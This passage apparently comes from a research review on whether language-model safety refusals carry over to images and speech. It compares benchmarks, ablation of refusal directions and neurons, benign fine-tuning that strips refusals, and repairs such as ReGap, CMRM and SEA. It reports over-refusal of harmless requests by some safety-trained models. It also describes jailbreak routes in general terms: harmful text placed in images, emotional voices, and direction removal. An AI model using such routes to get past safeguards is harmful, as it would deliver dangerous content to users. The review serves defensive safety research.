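Results from the versions with added safety data suggest that refusing unsafe text and refusing unsafe images are partly separate abilities. Text-only safety training lowered Tulu-2's unsafe rate by 24 points on text but by less than 5 on images. Mixing VLGuard into LLaMA-2-Chat's visual training almost eliminated unsafe answers to images but left the rate for text at 44.8 percent. These models kept LLaVA's architecture, so a simple connector does not prevent a model from learning to refuse unsafe images.

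Some of this safety comes from refusing too much. The version that received VLGuard after its visual training refused 73 percent of harmless text requests. Zhang and colleagues' Mixed model refused nearly as large a share of the harmless but risky-sounding requests it was given with a blank image.

### How far newer models have closed the difference

Li and colleagues tested ten open models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, on 472 harmful requests. They presented each request as typed text, as writing inside an image, and as a picture of the harmful subject. With both kinds of image, the typed text asked only for the steps to carry out the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

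| Model | Typed request | Request written in the image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

When a harmful request is written in an image, it reaches Qwen3-VL-8B's language model only through the encoder and the connector. The model still refuses it almost as often as the typed version, so visual tokens can trigger a refusal. Pictures do so less reliably than written text, perhaps because they imply a harmful request without stating it. Some may also be ambiguous enough that a helpful answer is reasonable.

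Li and colleagues also searched the language models for neurons that cause refusals, by setting each candidate to its average value on safe requests and measuring the effect. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for text but at most nine for images. Disabling the text neurons cut refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average, so refusals of images depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of text. Disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures. The pattern also held in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal. Li and colleagues did not examine the connectors.

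They also argue that text safety occupies only about five directions in the model's vectors, while visual safety needs at least 50. The claim about text is doubtful. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. The effect levelled off early, but most refusals remained, so most of what produces them must lie outside these directions.

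The remaining gap depends heavily on the wording of the question. Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe, a benchmark that combines safe and unsafe text with safe and unsafe images. The model refused 89 percent of the harmful pictures in Li and colleagues' test, but it gave harmful answers to 92.5 percent of HoliSafe's innocent-looking questions about unsafe images. When the text was explicitly unsafe as well, it gave harmful answers 27.1 percent of the time.

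*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found the reverse. Attacks succeeded 47.2 percent of the time when the text expressed the harm and 32.3 percent when the image did. Poor understanding of the pictures may explain this, since adding text to the harmful images nearly doubled the success rate.

By 2025, commercial models showed little difference in how often they gave harmful answers to text prompts and to prompts with images. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models with 726 prompts by professional red teamers, people who try to make models misbehave. Half the prompts were text only, and half were equivalent versions with images. Human raters found harmful content in 26 percent of GPT-5's answers to text and 27 percent of its answers to prompts with images. The rates were 20 and 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Mistral's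 Pixtral Large did worse on text, at 60 against 50 percent. Some of the image prompts paired harmful text with a harmless picture, which makes the two halves more alike than in Xu and colleagues' test. Ford and colleagues could use the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not tell whether the near-equal rates came from safety training on images or from separate filters.

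## Testing whether text safety training holds for speech

Speech and text can be compared more cleanly than images and text, because a typed request and a recording of someone reading it contain the same words, whereas a photograph and its caption never match that closely. Most recent audio models refuse plain harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo those refusals without changing the encoder or the connector.

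### From sound to the language model

Most audio models repeat the pattern of encoder, connector and language model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, write the path of a recording $a$ as

$$\tilde{e}_a=\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}_a(a))$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_a$ is the encoder, often taken from the speech-recognition model Whisper, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the connector. Audio Flamingo 3 uses a two-layer MLP connector, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and DeSTA2.5-Audio uses a Q-Former. According to *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training typically follows LLaVA's two stages, except that developers also train the encoder in the first stage.

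An older design, the cascade, first transcribes the recording and then gives the transcript to an ordinary language model. Text safety training applies directly because the language model receives only text. But the transcript omits the speaker's tone and apparent age, and any background sounds.

Some direct models behave almost like cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared direct models with cascades built on the same language models. When the direct model Ultravox and its matching cascade both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade. In judging whether a text was positive or negative, its chance-corrected agreement with the cascade was 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for Ultravox. Billa also found that the words of the transcript emerged inside the language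 models, which needed this text information to do their tasks. Refusals learned from text could therefore carry over to speech because the model has, in effect, transcribed the request.

### Ten models and six tones of voice

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesised 520 harmful requests in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. Each emotional voice came in three strengths, making 8,320 recordings in total with the neutral ones. They replaced any emotional recording unless at least three listeners agreed on its tone and strength.

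They tested ten models and measured two rates. The non-refusal rate is the share of replies that contain no standard refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o judged to both follow the request and provide harmful information. The table gives percentages for eight of the models, with the speech figures averaged over the six tones.

| Model | Non-refusal, text | Non-refusal, speech | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, speech |
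|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 19.81 | 86.95 | 23.65 | 28.12 |
| SALMONN-13B | 30.38 | 75.19 | 48.46 | 73.55 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 | 79.59 | 45.19 | 68.21 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 29.61 | 19.04 | 15.06 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 10.13 | 1.15 | 4.88 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.92 | 9.94 | 1.35 | 3.39 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

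When requests were spoken instead of written, SALMONN-7B's non-refusal rate rose by 67.14 points, but its unsafe rate rose by only 4.47. The non-refusal rate counts replies that contain no refusal phrase, whether or not they are unsafe. On speech, at least 58.8 percent of replies contained no refusal phrase but were not unsafe. The model may have misheard the request, described the recording, or answered too vaguely to be useful. On text, at least 3.8 percent of replies contained a refusal phrase but were still unsafe, which can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

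SALMONN-7B stopped producing its usual refusals, but the figures don't show how often it understood the requests it didn't refuse. A listening test, in which the model repeats each request, would help settle this. Chen and colleagues found a smaller version of the same pattern. When they moved plain harmful requests from text to speech, the average share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 10 to 26 percent across five models, while the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.04 to 0.05.

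Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training is more vulnerable in speech than in text, although the unsafe rate was higher for speech in six of the ten models and lower in the other four. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also reports mixed results, with Phi-4 giving more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 to text. The largest increases in the unsafe rate in the table are for SALMONN-13B and Typhoon-audio, which already gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the typed requests. Audio training may have weakened these models' refusals of text too, but Feng and colleagues did not test the original language models for comparison.

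Tone of voice affected safety in some models. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 16.9 percent of strongly angry requests, but to less than 4 percent of mildly or moderately angry ones. SALMONN-7B gave unsafe answers most often to a neutral voice (34.2 percent) and least often to a fearful one (21.7 percent). Feng and colleagues report that most models were least safe when the emotion was of medium strength, but their figures show this for only five of the ten. Because the words were the same in every tone, the differences must come from how the model processed the sound, which could be in the encoder, the connector or the language model.

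### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Newer models have mostly closed the gap between text and speech for plain requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same content in both forms. Without jailbreaks, all the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of harmful requests, and switching to speech made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5 percent in English text and 92.1 percent in clear speech. Xu and colleagues had found a far larger difference between images and their captions.

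Other safeguards carried over less well. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers, it revealed them in 23.9 percent of typed requests and 77.7 percent of clearly spoken ones. The open models revealed slightly fewer secrets in speech than in text, but they revealed at least two thirds of them in typed requests.

Wang and colleagues also tested requests that become risky only because of who is speaking or listening. In one set, a child's voice asked for help with tasks meant for adults, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, without acknowledging the child, and Gemini-3-Pro did so 59.5 percent of the time. When the researchers added "The speaker is a child" to the transcript and took the safest answer from three strong text models, 92.5 percent of those answers were safe.

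In some cases the model detects the risk but does not act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people talking in the background 57.5 percent of the time. But when a user raised a sensitive subject while other people were in earshot, it warned the user or held back only 8.3 percent of the time. Veikherman and colleagues found a similar problem with images.

### Where the refusal takes effect

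Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the part of an audio model that refusals depend on. At several points in five models, they averaged the internal vectors for harmful and for harmless spoken requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $r$, scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from each vector $x$:

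$$x_{\perp}=x-(x^{T}r)\,r$$

They rescaled the result to the original length of $x$ and measured how the model's inclination to refuse changed:

$$G=\log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the first token of its answer. $R$ contains tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive $G$ means the model leans towards refusing.

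In Qwen2.5-Omni, $G$ averaged 6.85 for harmful speech. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered $G$ by 7.10, to slightly below zero, while removing the matching direction at the connector's output lowered it by only 0.013. In all five audio models, removal had its largest effect in the language model. Removing a direction calculated from typed requests at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni had 99 percent as much effect on speech as the first removal at that layer, which suggests that the model refuses speech and text in largely the same way.

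The tiny effect at the connector is less informative than it looks, because the harmful meaning of a sentence depends on a combination of many audio vectors, and removing one direction probably leaves the request intelligible. Removing 16 directions at the connector lowered $G$ by only 0.14, but setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered it by 4.7. The experiment is good evidence that refusals depend on the later layers of the language model, but it doesn't show that the connector always conveys a request clearly enough to trigger a refusal.

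The figure of 7.10 partly reflects writing style, because only the harmless requests came from templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 was 1.79, still far larger than at layer 8. Changing $G$ also doesn't always change the full answer. Removing the direction turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's.

Lin and colleagues argue that vectors calculated from speech can't be used to increase refusals, because harmful and safe requests are arranged differently inside the model for speech than for text. They tried two such vectors in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and both made the models less safe. The first pointed from harmful requests towards safe ones. Its failure is unsurprising, because Foo and Lee made Qwen2.5-Omni more inclined to refuse by adding a vector that pointed the opposite way. The failure of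 the second, which pointed from harmful requests the model answered to ones it refused, is better evidence for their argument.

### Harmless training that removes refusals

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, and then tested them on harmful requests. They froze the audio encoders and trained only the language models, using LoRA. Some runs used a random selection of the questions, and others used the questions most similar to harmful requests in wording, sound or the model's own features. The table gives the percentage of 520 spoken harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

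| Model | Before | After training on a random quarter | Highest after any selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 37.69 |

In the worst run, Kimi-Audio was trained on the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests, and it then refused at most 13 percent of the harmful requests. The result was fragile, since adding café noise to the training recordings cut the share of harmful requests it complied with to 0.96 percent. On a second set of harmful requests, training without the noise raised that share only from 14.2 to 26.3 percent.

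The encoder and connector produce the same vectors for a given recording before and after this training, so the lost refusals must come from changes in the language model. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but stop refusing. The unchanged vectors don't prove this, because the language model may have become worse at interpreting them. Better evidence is that a typed instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the rate of harmful answers to below 1 percent, from between 24 and 66 percent, in one badly affected version of each model. This suggests the models could still recognise the harmful requests, although the instruction may have made them refuse everything more often.

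Roh and colleagues also think that the connector's design affects the damage. They trained two of the models on the same questions as either speech or text:

| Model | Before | Trained on speech | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Their explanation is that Audio Flamingo 3's MLP connector places speech far from text, in a region where refusal training had little effect, so further training on speech easily weakens refusals there. They say Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output directly to the language model, which keeps speech and text closer together.

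The explanation is plausible, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish it. Although both are built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, their audio training differed, and the learning rate for Qwen2.5-Omni was five times as high. Foo and Lee also describe a connector in Qwen2.5-Omni, as do Chen and colleagues, which casts doubt on the claimed difference in design. A fairer test would be to train several connectors between the same encoder and language model, then repeat the fine-tuning with each.

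### A limit on how much behaviour can differ

Chen and colleagues prove that if speech and text produce similar enough representations inside a model, its behaviour must be similar too. Let $P_{\mathrm{speech}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{text}}$ be the distributions of those representations for the same set of requests in the two forms. The theorem measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If this divergence is at most $d$, then for any set of outputs $U$, such as all refusals,

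$$\left|\Pr_{\mathrm{speech}}(U)-\Pr_{\mathrm{text}}(U)\right|\le\sqrt{d/2}$$

To prove this, let $f(z)$ be the probability that the model's output belongs to $U$ when its internal representation is $z$. The probability of such an output is the average of $f$ over the speech distribution for speech inputs and over the text distribution for text inputs. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{d/2}$.

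For $d=0.02$, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.10$. A model that refuses 95 percent of a set of typed requests must therefore refuse at least 85 percent of the spoken versions. The same limit applies to failures, so a jailbreak that works on 80 percent of typed requests must work on at least 70 percent of the spoken versions.

| $d$ | Largest possible difference | Refusals of speech, if 95% on text | Jailbreak success on speech, if 80% on text |
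|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | at least 85% | at least 70% |
| 0.22 | 33 points | at least 62% | at least 47% |
| 0.50 | 50 points | at least 45% | at least 30% |
| 2.00 | 100 points | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Bringing speech closer to text helps safety only to the extent that the model handles text safely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, text jailbreaks converted to speech often worked at least as well as attacks designed for audio.

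They estimated the divergence at the last layer of two models for three kinds of jailbreak prompt. The values for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33, while those for InteractiveOmni were all above 3, so the theorem gave a guarantee in only two of the six cases. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence was larger in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The connector's output may therefore differ considerably from text without changing the model's behaviour, because the language model's later layers can reduce the difference.

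### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the model's behaviour depends only on the shared representation $z$, not on whether $z$ came from speech or text. In a transformer, each new word of the answer can draw on stored vectors from every layer and every input position, so $z$ would have to include all of these. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence one layer at a time, after reducing the vectors to 15 dimensions. Discarding dimensions can lower the true divergence but never raise it, so their estimates may be too small to support the guarantee.

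But a large divergence doesn't mean the model will behave differently on speech than on text. If one number in the representation always marked the input as speech, the divergence would be infinite, even if that number had no effect on the model's answers.

Other measures of similarity can't replace the divergence. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of vectors are arranged. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text scored as similar, but the later layers still favoured different answers for the two. This is consistent with the theorem, because the measure ignores any shift that moves all the speech vectors together, and such a shift can make the divergence large.

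The guarantee also covers only the average over a set of requests. On 1,000 reasoning questions, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only as text and 107 correctly only as speech. Its overall accuracy was 12.6 points higher on text, but it answered 34 percent of the questions correctly in only one of the two forms. A model could similarly refuse text and speech requests at the same rate while refusing different requests in each form.

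The distributions must also describe the inputs the model receives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a divergence measured on ordinary recordings guarantees nothing about recordings an attacker has altered.

They treat the cascade as the extreme case, with $d=0$. If the transcript is accurate, every refusal and every failure on text carries over to speech. But a cascade can't adapt its answer to a child's voice.

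## Bringing image representations closer to text

If models comply with harmful requests because image vectors lie too far from text vectors, reducing that distance should restore refusals. If changing the connector's training is enough to restore them, the connector was part of the fault. In the most direct test, a change to the connector's first training stage lowered LLaVA's average unsafe rate from 50.4 to 44.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for typed requests. Other repairs work much better, but they intervene in the language model, and one of the most effective is not designed to reduce the distance.

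### Measuring the gap

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the representation gap with the modality integration rate (MIR). It compares image and text tokens at each of the language model's $K$ layers:

$$\mathrm{MIR}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\;\omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

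Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the image and text vectors at layer $k$. The factor $\alpha_k$ rescales them so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ discards outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the average and the spread of two sets of vectors. If the vectors are single numbers, with averages $\mu_v$ and $\mu_t$ and standard deviations $s_v$ and $s_t$, the FID is $(\mu_v-\mu_t)^2+(s_v-s_t)^2$.

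The researchers compared MIR with the unsafe rate of a few LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4 models on HADES, a set of 750 harmful typed requests, each with a related picture. The unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR measured after instruction tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured after the connector's first training stage. The two MIR measurements correlated at 0.93, so the researchers conclude that the gap between image and text representations arises in the first stage and persists.

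These are too few models to establish a general relationship. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The appendix lists MIR for five existing models, but they have only three different values after the first stage, because two pairs of LLaVA models share a pretrained connector. The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect safety.

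### Penalising distance while the connector trains

Changing the gap on purpose is a better test. Yang and colleagues' method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the first training stage, when only the connector learns:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{caption}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|f_a^v-f_b^t\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual captioning error. The second is the average squared distance between the image's $m$ visual tokens and the $n$ word vectors of its text, measured at the language model's input. The researchers used this simpler penalty because MIR takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. They chose $\alpha$ during a warm-up phase so that the two terms were about equal, then kept it fixed. They then did instruction tuning as usual.

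In the original LLaVA, image-text distances were more than 30 times as large as text-text distances. These distances depend on vector length as well as direction, so the length of the visual token vectors could account for much of the ratio. ReGap greatly reduced the distances, and the reduction persisted after instruction tuning. The table gives unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B after the researchers tuned its language model with LoRA.

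| Test | Text only | No repair | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, pictures from the web | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, adversarial pictures | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures of words | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
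| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The largest improvement, 16.3 percentage points, was for pictures from the web. On average, ReGap closed about 15 percent of the difference between typed requests and requests with images. It worked best on HADES, where the typed request is itself harmful. It made almost no difference on FigStep, which shows the harmful request as writing in a picture. ReGap therefore seems to restore some refusals of harmful text that adding a picture had weakened, but to do little about harm that appears only in the picture.

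The other two models improved more. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5 to 30.6 percent, and MiniGPT-4's average on HADES fell from 54.4 to 30.1 percent. MiniGPT-4 uses a Q-Former, so the benefit isn't limited to MLP connectors. However, the researchers had trained it on incomplete data, and it couldn't follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks. They checked by hand whether its answers were reasonable, but reported no scores on ordinary tasks for either model.

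These results point to the connector's training, but they do not fully isolate the connector, because instruction tuning then adapted the language model to the new visual tokens. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty that pulls the tokens towards an unrelated caption. If unsafe answers fell just as much, closeness to the matching text would not explain the original drop.

A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a safer model either. ReGap lowered LLaVA's MIR after instruction tuning from 3.81 to 1.85, below the 2.53 of ShareGPT4V without ReGap. Yet ShareGPT4V gave unsafe answers 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for LLaVA with ReGap.

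Applying the penalty deeper in the language model worked less well than applying it at the input. On pictures from the web, the unsafe rate was 52.0 percent with the penalty at the input, 63.2 percent with it on the first three layers, and 63.5 percent with it on the last layer. On generated pictures, both deeper versions were slightly worse than no repair. Adding the penalty during instruction tuning sometimes stopped the model from producing any useful output. These results suggest that the input is the best place for this penalty, but they don't show that the fault is there, since only the connector's weights could change in the first stage.

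*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) also attributes the weakness to the connector, but its measurements suggest a cause deeper in the model. In Qwen2-VL, visual tokens were further from a set of "unsafe" text directions when an attack succeeded than when it failed. The difference was marginal in the shallow layers, which receive the connector's output first. If it grows only in later layers, the language model's processing probably produces much of it.

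### What closeness can cost

ReGap's penalty compares every visual token with every word, so it doesn't match a patch of sky to "sky" and a patch of dog to "dog". Let $\bar t$ be the average of the word vectors $t_1,\dots,t_n$. For any visual token $f$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|f-t_b\|^2=\|f-\bar t\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|t_b-\bar t\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, because the word vectors are fixed. The penalty therefore pulls all 576 visual tokens towards the same point, the average of the caption's word vectors. On its own, it would make every patch produce the same token and erase the picture's detail. The captioning error prevents this, because the language model can't describe different pictures from identical tokens. But a short caption may not require small print or the exact position of a cup, so those details could still be lost.

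If two visual tokens have the values 10 and 14, and two words have the values 0.5 and 1.5, the penalty is lowest when both tokens move to 1, where it equals 0.25. If the tokens moved to 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the two image patches would stay distinct, and their average and spread would match the text exactly, giving an FID of 0. But the penalty would be 0.5, twice as high, so it is a poor substitute for FID.

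The training-free connector in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* works more like the second option. It uses optimal transport to give the image features the same average and spread as the text vectors while moving them as little as possible. In the example, this map subtracts 12, divides by 4 and adds 1. Testing refusals with such a connector would help show whether text-like statistics are enough without pulling the tokens together.

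ReGap lowered scores on eight of ten benchmarks of ordinary tasks, most of them only slightly. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on TextVQA, the reading test. The ten scores average 47.1 before ReGap and 46.5 after, although the paper reports averages of 49.6 and 48.5.

The drop in reading ability matters because a model that reads poorly also has lower unsafe rates on written requests. Yang and colleagues combined ReGap with each of two hardened versions of the CLIP encoder, which on their own gave average unsafe rates of about 44 percent. The combinations reached about 33.5 percent. One cut the FigStep rate from 59.0 to 44.0 percent, although neither method alone had lowered it by more than about two points. The methods may work better together, or the combined models may read less well. The paper doesn't report the combined models' scores on ordinary tasks.

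### Aligning every layer

Text-guided alignment (TGA), the repair proposed by Xu and colleagues, acts throughout the language model. It follows from their finding that models refused harmful captions far more often than the matching images. For each training image, a LLaVA model writes a caption, and a search program retrieves a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. The caption goes through the language model alone, to provide a target. The retrieved text, the image and the instruction then go through together, and training adds this loss to the usual error in the answer:

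$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{guide}}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-\cos(\bar I_j,\bar C_j)+\log\big(1+e^{\cos(\bar R_j,\bar C_j)-\cos(\bar I_j,\bar C_j)}\big)\Big]$$

$\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ are the average vectors of the image, caption and retrieved text at layer $j$. The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second adds a penalty that is larger when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is.

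The resulting model refused 30.83 percent of gun pictures, compared with 1.95 percent for LLaVA-1.6 and 52.46 percent for the original language model given captions. Across seven kinds of content, its refusal rate for images was 53 to 77 percent of the language model's rate for captions. The model also kept its ordinary abilities. It answered 71.7 percent of science questions correctly, compared with 67.9 percent for a LLaVA-1.5 built on the same language model, and the two models scored within 0.1 points of each other on a general visual test.

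TGA trains the connector, then the whole model, so its success doesn't show which part caused the weakness. Part of the gain may not depend on how close image representations are to text, since another model, trained to unlearn harmful answers using text alone, refused 21.42 percent of the gun pictures. Higher scores also partly reflect refusals to describe harmless pictures, such as the glass of beer.

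### Correcting the model while it runs

Liu and colleagues, who found that even a blank image weakens LLaVA's refusals, proposed a repair that needs no training. Cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM) runs a request with a meaningless image and without any image, and takes the difference between the final input token's vectors. It then shifts the vector for the real input by that difference, in the direction of text:

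$$h^{*}=h_{\mathrm{image}}+\alpha\,(h_{\mathrm{text}}-h_{\mathrm{blank}})$$

If the blank image moves a value from 2 to 5, and the real image gives 6, a full correction ($\alpha=1$) subtracts the difference of 3 and gives 3, which keeps the 1 that the picture's content contributed. One version of CMRM calculates the difference for each request, and the other uses the main direction of the differences across a collection of requests. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VLGuard, shown for comparison, is ordinary safety training with images.

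| Input or repair | Unsafe rate, plain requests | Unsafe rate, jailbreak prompts | Accuracy, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 1.9% | 12.7% | – |
| With picture, no repair | 61.5% | 21.5% | 68.0% |
| CMRM, one shared direction | 5.4% | 8.3% | 65.9% |
| CMRM, separate for each request | 3.2% | 4.6% | 66.1% |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 2.0% | 0.8% | 69.3% |

On jailbreak prompts, CMRM made the model safer than it was with text alone, so it did more than undo the effect of the picture. Some of the extra safety may come from evasive answers. In one example, with the version that treats each request separately at full strength, the model replied only that it was sorry and didn't know what the user meant. Doubling the strength of the shared direction produced a similarly useless answer.

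CMRM is much less effective when the harmful content is in the image. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average unsafe rate only from 50.4 to 45.2 percent, and it raised the unsafe rate on FigStep from 59.0 to 62.8 percent.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* compares removing the average image shift with removing a random direction of the same size, a control that such experiments need. It tested each model on requests that the model had refused as text. When the requests came with pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9 percent of them. Removing the image shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9 percent, while removing the random direction left it at 15.9 percent. Removing the shift outperformed the random control in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer, and it had more effect in later layers than in early ones in all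 five models.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how refusals are counted. These figures count an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a standard phrase. When a language model judged the answers instead, it classed 81 to 95 percent of those given without the repair as refusals, and the average gain shrank from 41 points to 8. The directions also didn't transfer between the two models on which the researchers could test this. On Qwen2.5-VL, a typed instruction to ignore the image worked best.

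Moving image representations closer to text can also reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made models stricter in ten of the 22 settings they tested. When they subtracted the average shift caused by the image from Qwen3-VL-8B's representations, the model refused 64 of 100 harmless requests, down from 81. This is essentially CMRM's correction, which Liu and colleagues found increased refusals in LLaVA.

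*VLM-GUARD* (2025) describes a different approach, steering the model along directions that separate harmful from harmless text. The researchers ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless questions through the language model, subtracted the harmless vectors from the harmful ones, and extracted the main directions $V$ of the differences. At selected layers, the method checks whether the final input token leans towards the harmful side. If it does, a switch $g$ changes from 0 to 1, and the method strengthens that component at every position:

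$$h^{*}(Q)=h(Q)+\alpha\,g\,h(q)\,V^{T}V$$

$Q$ stands for all the input tokens and $q$ for the last one. The paper also describes removing the same component but doesn't explain how the two steps relate.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success fell from 34 to 6 percent for harmful requests with a blank image, and from 72 to 6 percent for requests that needed both picture and text. It also fell from 15 to 4 percent for text alone, so the method makes the model refuse more in general, beyond repairing the effect of images. Each test had only 100 prompts. On the requests that needed both inputs, a typed reminder to answer responsibly lowered attack success to 10 percent, a difference of four prompts from the method's result. The researchers measured answer quality only by fluency, so they couldn't detect needless refusals.

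### Teaching refusals without closing the gap

*SEA* (synthetic embedding augmented safety alignment; Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to refuse harmful images without moving their vectors. It starts from a text example, such as a harmful request and a good refusal. With the model frozen, it adjusts the encoder's output for a blank image until the model, given that output in place of a picture, describes the harmful activity. It then combines these synthetic vectors, which correspond to no actual picture, with the refusal and a reworded request that mentions only "this activity", and uses the resulting examples for safety training. The same procedure works for video and audio.

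To test it on video and audio, the researchers built VA-SafetyBench from MM-SafetyBench's requests in eight areas of harm. The videos show generated scenes, harmful phrases or both, and the audio recordings contain either the whole request or just the harmful phrase. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 6.1 percent of typed requests, but to 71.1 percent when the video showed both a generated scene and the harmful phrase.

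Each kind of input had its own model, trained on 3,000 examples, a third of them harmless. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a good answer to a bad one while staying close to the original model. The table gives average unsafe rates, which include typed requests, and the image model's score on MME, a general test of visual ability.

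| Safety training | Image | Video | Audio | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 34.5% | 20.2% | 1486 |
| Text only, fine-tuning | 13.3% | 8.7% | 11.9% | 1157 |
| SEA, fine-tuning | 1.9% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 1114 |
| Text only, DPO | 24.9% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 1433 |
| SEA, DPO | 10.0% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1463 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the untreated video model. The 34.5 percent here agrees with its detailed breakdown, while another table implies 52.7.

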